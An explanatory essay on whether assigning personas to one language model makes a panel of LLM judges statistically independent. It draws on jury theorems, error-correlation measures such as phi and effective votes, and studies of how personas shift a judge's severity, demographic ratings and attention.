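# Whether role-assigned personas make language model judgements independent

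## Panels of role-playing language models and what independence means

A role-based panel is a group of AI reviewers that a developer makes by giving one language model several roles. For example, a developer might send a code change for a payment service to one model three times, asking it to review the change as a senior engineer, as a security reviewer and as a sceptic who looks for reasons to refuse. Suppose the model approves the change all three times. Three approvals from people in those jobs would be good grounds for accepting it. Whether the model's three approvals are worth nearly as much depends on whether its judgements are independent, a term with a more exact meaning here than in everyday speech.

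A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. Its prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. Its context is everything it works from as it writes, including the prompt, the code under review and any earlier messages. A persona is a role, identity or character that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Adding a persona changes a few lines of the context but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores pieces of work, compares them, or accepts and rejects them. A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined, whether the judges are one model under several prompts or several different models. Deliberation is a procedure in which the judges see each other's verdicts or reasons before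 the final verdict.

Researchers were building role-based panels by 2023, when ChatEval had language models with different role descriptions debate the quality of a text. Commercial tools now offer such panels ready-made. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which documents an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, includes a sample instruction that assigns three reviewers to a proposed code change, one each for security, performance and test coverage. Another creates a user-experience specialist, a technical architect and a devil's advocate. Anthropic comments that this second example works well because the three roles are independent, by which it means that no role has to wait for another. Every team member runs on the lead session's model unless the developer or a setting specifies otherwise, and members can message each other.

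Such a division of labour can be useful without statistical independence. Three reviewers with separate checklists may cover more ground than one, and whether a reported bug is real doesn't depend on how many of them noticed it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar product, in which a team of agents looks for bugs in parallel and a human still decides whether to approve. But a developer can treat three approvals as corroboration only if one reviewer can miss a bug without the others missing it too.

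### The jury theorem

The argument for counting votes goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the judges are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of judges and approaches certainty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) identifies this theorem as the intuition behind panels of LLM judges.

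If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, since any one of the three could be the one that errs. The majority is right in both cases, so it is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges are instead copies that always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, however many copies vote.

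The developer with the payment service has a unanimous vote, which makes the gap between independent judges and copies wider. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel of K independent judges is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^K), where q = 1 − p is each judge's chance of error. For three judges who are each right 80% of the time, this is 64/65, or 98.5%. (If only approvals are counted, the figure also assumes that sound and faulty changes are equally common.) For three copies of one such judge, it is still 80%. The developer can't tell from the votes which kind of panel cast them, because a unanimous vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

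Most real panels fall somewhere between copies and independent judges. *Jury theorems with an opinion leader* are one way to model such panels. In *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter copies the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose three judges each copy the leader half of the time, and the leader and the judges are each right 80% of the time when judging alone. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the majority is right 84.8% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is right 93.1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if the leader is a habit that all three personas inherit from the same training and that settles each persona's verdict half of the time.

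### Independence given the true answer

Judges on a panel are independent, in the sense that matters here, if one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's once the true answer is known. Independent judges may still agree often, and good ones do, because they are responding to the same facts. Suppose that half of all code changes are faulty and that two independent judges are each right 80% of the time on both sound and faulty changes. Before either has judged a change, the second judge has a 50% chance of approving it. If the first judge approves, that chance rises to 68%, because the change is now more likely to be sound. But if the change is known to be faulty, the second judge has a 20% chance of approving it, whatever the first one decided.

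The definition is stricter than it looks, because judges share the item as well as its true answer, and an item can be easy or misleading. Sasahara and colleagues note that repeated samples from one model are strictly independent if the item, prompt and settings stay fixed. But this holds only for one item at a time. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on four code changes out of five and only 20% of the time on the fifth, where something in the code misleads it. Its overall accuracy would be 80%. A majority of three samples would be right 81.5% of the time, but the figure would fall back to 80% as more samples were added, because the panel would end up always right on the ordinary changes and always wrong on the misleading ones.

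According to a version of the jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when circumstances that all voters share sometimes mislead them, the accuracy of a very large group approaches the share of cases in which those circumstances favour the truth, plus half of any cases in which they are neutral. Extra votes cannot raise this limit. This sets a fairly demanding standard for a persona panel, whose roles have to change which items mislead the model.

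### Shared errors and influence

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes two pathways to false consensus among AI agents. The first is structural: a shared base model, training or prompting can correlate the agents' errors. In the second, dynamic pathway, agents move towards what looks like the consensus, whether or not it is correct.

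The structural pathway requires no contact between the judges. Even if a secret ballot keeps votes from affecting one another, they can still have common causes, such as the same evidence, concepts or method. Three personas on one model share its weights and training data, and they read the same code. If the model also wrote the code, it may have the same blind spots as a reviewer that it had as an author. *The End of Code Review* (2026) raises this risk even though it argues for automated review.

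Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models.

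Kohli tested how reliable a panel's unanimous verdicts are. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected fewer than one. Kohli estimates that the panel's effective number of votes, the number of independent judges it was equivalent to, was about two. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

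The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. One model under three personas would plausibly share even more errors than three models from three companies, but the evidence is mixed. In a separate panel of smaller open models, Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same family to share more errors than judges from different families, and found this on one dataset and the reverse on another.

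Judges that communicate can influence each other, in addition to whatever they already share. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role of a code-review system. In their first trials, which kept the reviewers apart, the system solved 77% of 105 programming tasks with one reviewer and 75% with two, a difference within the noise. Later they let a critic read the reviewer's report and respond. In one case the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real fault, which Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with an argument that cited no code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. This is a single selected case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, anyone who saw only the final verdicts would have counted two approvals, though one of the two judges had originally found the bug.

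When people deliberate, they pool their sources, so each person judges on more evidence but the group becomes less diverse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Discussion can therefore make a panel more accurate while making its final agreement weaker evidence.

To make judges independent, personas would have to counter both the judges' shared training and their influence on one another. They would have to lead the same model to make different mistakes on different items and, in a panel that deliberates, keep each judge from abandoning a well-founded verdict because the others disagree. Running the judges in separate contexts prevents them from influencing one another, but they still share the same training.

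### Wording, scores and errors

Reviews written under different personas usually look different, but this doesn't make them independent, because they can all miss the same error. Suppose that in the payment example the security reviewer writes about input validation, the senior engineer about the structure of the code and the sceptic about what happens if the release fails. None of the reviews mentions that a retry charges the customer twice.

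Scores can likewise differ without adding information. A model might arrive at the same estimate of quality under every persona, with the role affecting only how much quality it demands. If the engineer approves at 5 out of 10, the security reviewer at 6 and the sceptic at 8, they will disagree about every change scored between 5 and 8. But the majority verdict will always match the security reviewer's, because that threshold is the middle one, and the panel will approve unanimously whenever the sceptic approves. A single judge could therefore reproduce the majority verdicts with a threshold of 6, or the unanimous approvals with a threshold of 8.

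Quite different kinds of judge can also share the same severity and make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a specialised decision model, at marking work against a rubric. Both kinds of judge gave lower marks than the human raters. The LLM judges also repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when instructed to take care over scope and negation, which Jev's vendor warns it may read too literally. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this.

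Independence depends on which items each judge gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20 of the same 100 changes. If no two mistakes fall on the same change, the majority is right on all 100. If all three judges are wrong about the same 20 changes, the majority is right on 80. If the 60 mistakes fall in pairs on 30 changes, the majority is right on only 70, fewer than any single judge.

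*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) contains a real example from the middle of that range. Three classifiers built on the same model labelled speakers in council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were its own, and at least one of the other two shared the rest. A majority vote reached 87.7%, one percentage point above the best classifier. If the classifiers had been independent, with the same accuracies, the vote would have reached about 94.3%, a gain of more than seven points. These classifiers also worked from different examples and different stretches of the meeting, whereas three personas reviewing one code change all read the same thing.

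Changing only the prompt may do less to make judgements independent. Hossain and colleagues ran five small open models under two prompt styles, one that asked directly for the better response and one that asked for ratings first. On their main dataset, judges with different prompt styles shared errors just as much as judges with the same style.

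## How independence between judges is measured

Measuring how far a panel's judges share their errors requires a set of items with known correct verdicts. A researcher marks each judge right or wrong on every item, compares the marks for each pair of judges, and converts the result into an equivalent number of independent votes.

### From shared errors to effective votes

The usual measure of error correlation is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to right-or-wrong marks. If one judge errs on a share a of the items, another errs on a share b, and both err on a share c, then

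phi = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The product ab is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose two judges each misjudge 20 of the same 100 code changes. If they share four errors, the number expected by chance, phi is 0. If they share 12, phi is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. If they share all 20, phi is 1.

For a larger panel, the researcher averages phi over all the pairs and puts the mean into a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for sample surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers:

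n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

Here k is the number of judges and n_eff is the effective number of votes. The denominator is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the judges' average error. Three judges with a mean phi of 0.5 have 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 effective votes. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/(mean phi), which is 2 in this example. Even a hundred such judges would have slightly fewer than two effective votes.

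The result describes how stable an average is and doesn't measure the accuracy of a majority vote. It assumes that the judges err about equally often and that all pairs are about equally correlated. Judges that differ only in severity break the first assumption and can look more independent than they are.

To check the second assumption, Kohli also arranges the phi values in a k × k table and divides k by the table's largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue measures how much of the judges' variation follows their strongest common pattern. It is 1 if no two judges are correlated and k if all of them err on the same items. When every pair has the same positive correlation, this method gives the same result as the Kish formula.

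To estimate how much correlated errors reduce the panel's accuracy, which neither figure measures, Kohli simulated a panel of independent voters with the real judges' error rates. He tallied how often each judge gave each verdict for each correct answer, with separate tallies for items of low, medium and high human disagreement. For every item, he then drew each judge's vote independently from the tallies, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The estimated loss is the difference between the simulated and the actual accuracy.

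### Nine judges, then 32

Kohli's main dataset, published in May 2026, was the set of 1,000 sentence pairs on which the panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The mean phi among the nine judges was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes, and the eigenvalue version gives 2.16. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, and about 94% for the simulated panel of independent voters. Five judges would have provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6 (1/0.391). Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

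He repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on choosing the more plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI), and on choosing the better of two responses (RewardBench). The effective number of votes stayed between 1.99 and 2.48.

Kohli also estimated that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language-inference datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. He drew ten labels per item from the pooled labels of 100 annotators, so his estimate can't reflect any tendency of two particular people to err on the same items. The estimate falls short of ten because some items divide people more than others. Even judges drawn independently for each item would provide only about half as many effective votes as there are judges, so nine is the wrong benchmark for the models.

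Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran a larger panel on the same three inference tasks in September. Their 32 models came from ten providers and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. On the right-or-wrong measure, the panel provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine older models. By the Kish formula, these figures imply a mean phi of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. Adding 23 judges and using newer models therefore didn't make the judgements independent. The higher phi doesn't show that newer models are more alike, because the larger panel included several models from most of its providers.

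### A correlated panel that beat its best member

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best judge. In July, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) reported such a panel from Amazon in *SynthAVE*. The judges decided whether a product description supported, contradicted or left open a stated attribute, such as a colour. Seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, each judged 12,726 products under three prompts, which made 21 judges. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.36, so they provided about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

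| Panel | Effective votes | Majority right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI (main dataset), 9 judges | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI, 9 judges | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI, 9 judges | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench, 9 judges | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Li and colleagues, MNLI, 32 judges | 1.97 | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| Li and colleagues, SNLI, 32 judges | 2.23 | 86.5% | 85.3% |
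| Li and colleagues, AlphaNLI, 32 judges | 2.00 | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, products, 21 judges | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

These results are compatible because phi measures how strongly errors cluster on certain items, whereas a majority vote is wrong only on items where more than half of the judges err. Suppose two very large panels both have a mean phi of 0.43, and their judges err independently on any one item. In the first panel, each judge errs 60% of the time on the same half of the items and never on the rest. Each judge is right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 50% of the time because it is wrong on every item in that half. In the second panel, each judge errs 45% of the time on the same one item in twelve and never on the rest. Each judge is right about 96% of the time, and the majority is always right.

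The real panels differed in a similar way. On Kohli's main dataset, the average judge was wrong about 32% of the items and the majority vote was wrong about 28%, so voting removed few errors. On the Amazon products, the average judge was wrong on 12% and the majority vote on about 5%.

Some of the Amazon panel's lead may come from how Scarinci and colleagues set the reference labels. A program had generated each product text to fit a chosen label. The panel's majority agreed with that label for 88.9% of the products, and those labels stood without human review, so the panel was automatically scored as right on them. An expert checked 400 of these products and overturned 3% of the labels. Weighted for how the sample was drawn, this suggests that the panel was wrong but scored as right on about 2% of the whole dataset. Correcting those labels would lower its accuracy to about 93%. The effect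 on the best single judge's accuracy would depend on how often it had disagreed with the panel on those products. If it had disagreed on half of them and been right each time, the panel's lead would be about one percentage point rather than three.

### Several prompts on one model

Scarinci and colleagues report the most relevant figures for role-based panels, a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. They used one model per family, so the 0.53 is the correlation between different prompts on the same model. One of the three prompts was direct, another added structure and examples, and the third assigned the model a role with systematic guidelines.

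If five judges on one model had the same correlation, they would provide 5/(1 + 4 × 0.53) = 1.6 effective votes, and adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.53, or 1.9. This is an extrapolation from a narrow task on which only one of the three prompts assigned a role, and several of the models are now old. Five contrasting personas might be more or less correlated than these prompts were.

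The different prompts may have contributed nothing to even the 1.6 votes, because repeated sampling under a single prompt can produce about as many. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven open-weight models judge, ten times per item, whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the same formula, five would be equivalent to between 1.06 and 1.67. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ from Amazon's.

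On average, a single judge in the Amazon study was right 88.0% of the time, a panel of one model under three prompts 89.9%, and a panel of three models under one prompt 91.8%. The three-prompt panel's gain over a single judge was 1.9 points, about half the three-model panel's gain. But the comparison doesn't include one model sampled three times under one prompt, so it also can't show how much of the 1.9-point gain came from the differences between the prompts.

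Kohli also tested several prompt changes on his nine models. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. All nine judges received the same altered prompt in each run, so these trials don't test a panel with mixed prompts. Kohli lists personas among the more radical changes that could alter the correlation.

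A prompt can also change many verdicts without making a judge much more independent. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time and compared its new verdicts with simulated ones that changed just as often, but at random. In 86 of 91 comparisons, the real verdicts stayed more closely associated with the rest of the panel than nearly all of the simulated ones. Counting changed verdicts would therefore overstate the independence gained. (Some of the changes may have come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from the new order.)

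### Scores, verdicts and human opinion

Some studies correlate the judges' scores instead of their errors. This can mislead, since accurate judges tend to give similar scores even if they share no errors.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, report both kinds of figure for 13 open-weight judges. The mean correlation between scores was 0.49 on each of two datasets with human ratings and 0.71 on a third, UltraFeedback, which implies ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 votes. They link the higher correlation to GPT-4's role in producing UltraFeedback's reference labels. But those labels are not used to calculate the correlation between the judges' scores, so any effect would have to come through the judges' training. When Acharya and colleagues instead recorded whether each judge came close to the reference scores, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.53 on UltraFeedback and 0.47 to 0.53 on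 one of the human-rated datasets. The difference between the datasets disappeared, and three judges were worth about 1.5 votes on either.

Li and colleagues object to right-or-wrong marks for a different reason. Suppose 60% of people choose one label for an item, 30% a second and 10% a third. A judge that picks the second label and a judge that picks the third are both marked wrong, although more people chose the second. Li and colleagues therefore compared their panel's mix of labels on each item with that of 100 human annotators, and calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the annotators' mix as well as the panel did. The panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels on the three tasks.

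They also measured the variety in the judges' departures from human opinion, and by that measure the same 32 judges were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 human labels. Part of this increase arises because the measure squares the correlations before averaging them, which shrinks any number between 0 and 1. Squaring the phi values in the Kish formula alone raises the MNLI result from 1.97 to 3.54. Squaring also removes the sign, so errors that cancel out are counted as if they were repeated. Effective numbers from different papers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

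When a code change is clearly sound or faulty, a judge's decision to accept or reject it can be marked right or wrong. If competent reviewers would disagree about the change, the range of human opinion may be a better standard.

### Other sources of correlation

Wrong or disputed labels can produce a high phi, so a high value doesn't prove that judges share a blind spot. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on that item. This problem grows as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong and that the judges are independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the wrong labels alone produce a phi of about 0.10. If each is right 95% of the time, they produce a phi of about 0.45, because half of the recorded errors then come from wrong labels.

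Disputed labels account for part of Kohli's result. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on 22, fewer than half of the annotators supported the "correct" answer. But when he kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes.

Rounding can create disputed labels too. In the comparison of LLM judges with the decision model Jev, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets of work marked mainly on graded scales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* acknowledges that noisy labels or a shared tendency to mark low could produce this. In one set of essays, 46.8% of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and were rounded up, so judges that chose the lower level were all counted as wrong. The Amazon labels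 may have had the opposite effect, because an error shared by most of the panel could pass into the reference labels and count as correct.

Item difficulty also raises phi, because judges that have nothing else in common still tend to fail on hard items. To estimate this effect, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserved each judge's error rate and the difference between easy and hard items, but broke any other link between the judges. Mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060. However, human disagreement is only a rough guide to difficulty for models. An item that seems obvious to people but misleads every model would count as easy, so the estimate would leave out the correlation it causes.

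Whether to remove the effect of difficulty depends on what the measurement is for. A researcher who wants to know what the models have in common because of similar training should remove it as far as possible. A developer deciding how far to trust a unanimous approval should leave it in, since the panel is equally wrong whether the judges missed a fault because of their shared training or because the fault was hard to see.

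Pooling good and bad items can also create a correlation where none exists. In the study by Zhang and Martinez, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, accepted about 79% of the wrong answers and rejected about 12% of the right ones under one prompt. If two judges had these error rates and their errors were independent given the true answer, their phi on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still be 0.44, higher than the mean in Kohli's panel. This is because both judges are lenient and so make most of their errors on the wrong answers. Calculated separately for the right and the wrong answers, phi would be 0 in each group.

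Researchers should therefore calculate phi separately for truly good and truly bad items. Kohli did the equivalent in his main dataset by grouping items according to which of the three possible answers was correct. He found between 1.85 and 2.40 effective votes in each group, so pooling doesn't explain his result. For the payment service, the correlation on faulty changes matters most, since a unanimous approval does harm only when the change is faulty. A panel's overall phi could be low because its judges raise different false alarms about sound code, even if they miss nearly all the same faults.

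## What a persona changes in one model's verdicts

Suppose the developer with the payment service tells the reviewer model, in its prompt, to act as a demanding security engineer. The model may become stricter about approving any code change. It may focus on different things, such as how the code checks user input. It may also judge more or fewer changes correctly. One persona can have all three effects, but they have different consequences for a panel. Greater strictness only moves the line between approval and refusal, which the developer could do with a threshold. A change of focus might lead the model to find a fault it would otherwise miss, and a second persona adds to the first only if it has an effect of this kind.

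### Severity

Two judges' scores can correlate about equally well with human scores and still differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models without personas, including Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, score 977 Portuguese-language exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the most severe judge scored the essays 219 points lower than the most lenient one. Calibrating the judges against essays with known human scores removed the differences in severity, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays. Only the disagreement that remains after calibration could make a second judge useful, and some of it may be noise.

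The wording of a prompt can affect how strictly a model scores, even without a persona. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges from strictest to most lenient stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for a set of English ones (0.56).

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave judges strict and lenient personas directly. They had two models answer questions in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning, then asked five small judge models whether each answer was correct. Each judge was tested without a persona and with each of six personas. The strict persona was a highly critical academic reviewer who lowers the score when uncertain, and the lenient one was a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The others were an industry professional, a logician, a safety auditor and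 a helpfulness evaluator. With each persona, every judge gave 64,824 one-word verdicts and another 64,824 after written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and its last column shows the gap between the best and worst of the six personas.

| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Gap across six personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 0.08 |
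| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | One word | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | One word | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 1.06 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 11.74 |
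| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 10.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 6.15 |

Personas barely changed the accuracy of the two most accurate judges, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, when they answered in one word. The large losses came from weaker judges in the strict and lenient roles. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 10.2 percentage points as the lenient teacher, and Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 as the strict reviewer when it reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-3.1-8B began accepting wrong answers because the attempt was reasonable, and that Phi-4-mini began doubting correct answers. If so, the roles made the judges more lenient or more severe, which reduced their accuracy because an answer in this task either matches the reference or doesn't.

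No persona had the same effect across all models and settings. The strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by nearly 12 points with written reasoning and by about one point without it. Laddha and colleagues note that reasoning can make a judge more sensitive to its persona. With reasoning, the gap between personas widened in three of the five judges but narrowed in Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts were more accurate with each of the six personas than with no persona. Since the strict and lenient roles both helped, the gain probably didn't come from making the model stricter or more lenient.

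The stability of the stronger judges is limited evidence about role-based panels. Every judge saw the correct answer, which a code reviewer would not have, and was told to look only at the student's final answer. A persona focused on practicality or cautious language therefore had little room to change the verdict. The judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change. Laddha and colleagues conclude that their personas don't redirect a strong judge's verdict, but Qwen3-14B misjudged roughly 6,900 answers under each persona, and the totals don't show whether these were always the same answers. A ten-point fall in accuracy means that at least a tenth of the verdicts changed, but many verdicts can also change when accuracy falls by only a tenth of a point.

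### Demographic personas

Some developers give a judge a gender, age or ethnicity instead of a job, usually to represent people who might see the work differently. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) checked whether this works on questions with no single right answer. They had 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. For each item, they compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings of real annotators from the group named in the prompt, and scored the match from 0 to 1.

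In the 12 models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, the personas had almost no effect on average, but the effect varied by group. Telling a model to answer as a White person or as a man brought its verdicts slightly closer to those annotators' judgements, while telling it to answer as a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved them further away. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black annotators, and the loss reached 0.074 on offensiveness alone. In the 11 models without instruction tuning, personas improved the match for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the problem.

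The direction of the errors suggests that the personas mostly changed how severely the judges rated comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators did overall, but the Black persona raised the instruction-tuned judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female persona raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. The more a persona raised a judge's offensiveness ratings, the further the judge moved from the group it was meant to represent (a correlation of −0.93).

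On politeness, higher ratings improved the match with human ratings, because the judges had rated the emails too low to begin with. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judges in the direction in which the group actually differed. A panel of demographic personas could therefore disagree about offensiveness in a way that looks like a range of viewpoints but mainly reflects the model's assumptions about what each group finds offensive. The comparison has only about six human ratings per item, though Occhipinti and colleagues found the same pattern with measures that are less sensitive to this limitation.

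### Attention

Personas have a much clearer effect on what a model treats as important, even in recent models. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a fictional patient's screening record for a cancer drug trial. An AI assistant had marked the patient as eligible, although a genetic result was still pending and the patient was taking a drug that the trial's rules excluded. The researchers wrote 800 reviewer profiles, 200 for each of four professional groups, and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each review the record under every profile. The simulated reviewers chose whether to prioritise the genetic evidence, the compatibility of the patient's medication, or a complete check of all requirements.

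The models' choice of what to put first followed the assigned role. Under the pharmacist profiles, they put medication first in 97.5% to 100% of reviews. Under the profiles of molecular and pathology specialists, GPT and Gemini always put the genetic evidence first, and Claude did so in 66% of reviews. Under the trial coordinator and clinical investigator profiles, the models mostly chose the complete check. Zhu and colleagues summarise the link between role and priority with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the role doesn't help to predict the choice and 1 when it fully determines it. V was 0.928 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

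They then removed the profiles, leaving only identification numbers that sorted the runs into the same four groups. V fell to 0.063, and 58% to 63% of the reviews in each group favoured the complete check. Repeated sampling without personas would therefore not have produced the same variety of priorities.

This is good evidence that roles can redirect attention, but the profiles named a profession and also specified each professional's responsibilities and which aspects of the record to review, so the result partly shows that the models followed instructions. A developer might get the same effect from a checklist that assigns medication to one reviewer and genetics to another. The experiment also used a single record, so it can't show whether a pharmacist persona would still put medication first when the medication was fine and the serious fault lay elsewhere, which is when a fixed priority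 could do harm. Zhu and colleagues had no human reviewers to compare with the simulated ones.

The four personas might all notice both problems and only rank them differently, in which case a single thorough reviewer would have found as much. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues measured priorities and understanding separately. GPT-5.6 Luna played 1,000 scientists from four professional groups and chose which unanswered question in immunology to study next. The other three groups' choices differed from the senior investigators', with V between 0.25 and 0.46, but all four groups did equally well on a check of whether they understood the evidence. The check may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

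A persona can also change which of two options a model accepts more often. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to consider several versions of an accounting firm's contract letter from the client's side. Without personas, the model found a letter with revised liability terms acceptable 46.25% of the time and a letter with revised liability and payment terms acceptable 30.75% of the time. With 400 client profiles, the figures were 11.5% and 28.75%, reversing the order. The prompts differed in other ways, so the profiles may not account for the whole reversal. Some of the low acceptance was also written into the profiles, because 100 of the clients had a hostile attitude to trust. None of these clients accepted the letter with both revisions.

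### Expert labels and accuracy

Developers often call a reviewer an expert, hoping it will make fewer mistakes. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), at Wharton's Generative AI Labs, state their finding in the title of their December report, *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy*. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite it among several studies in which personas had a small effect on benchmark accuracy that varied by question and was hard to predict. They also cite Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), who found that expert personas improved performance on tasks that depend on alignment and worsened it on tasks that depend on retrieving knowledge.

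Better instruction-following may not protect a model from this. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, describes research on expert prompts in which the models most optimised to follow instructions gained the most in tone and safety but lost the most factual accuracy. By contrast, the strongest judges in the study by Laddha and colleagues were among the least affected, but they only had to compare an answer with a reference, whereas a model that answers a factual question has to supply the knowledge itself. Reviewing code or research without a reference answer is closer to answering a factual question.

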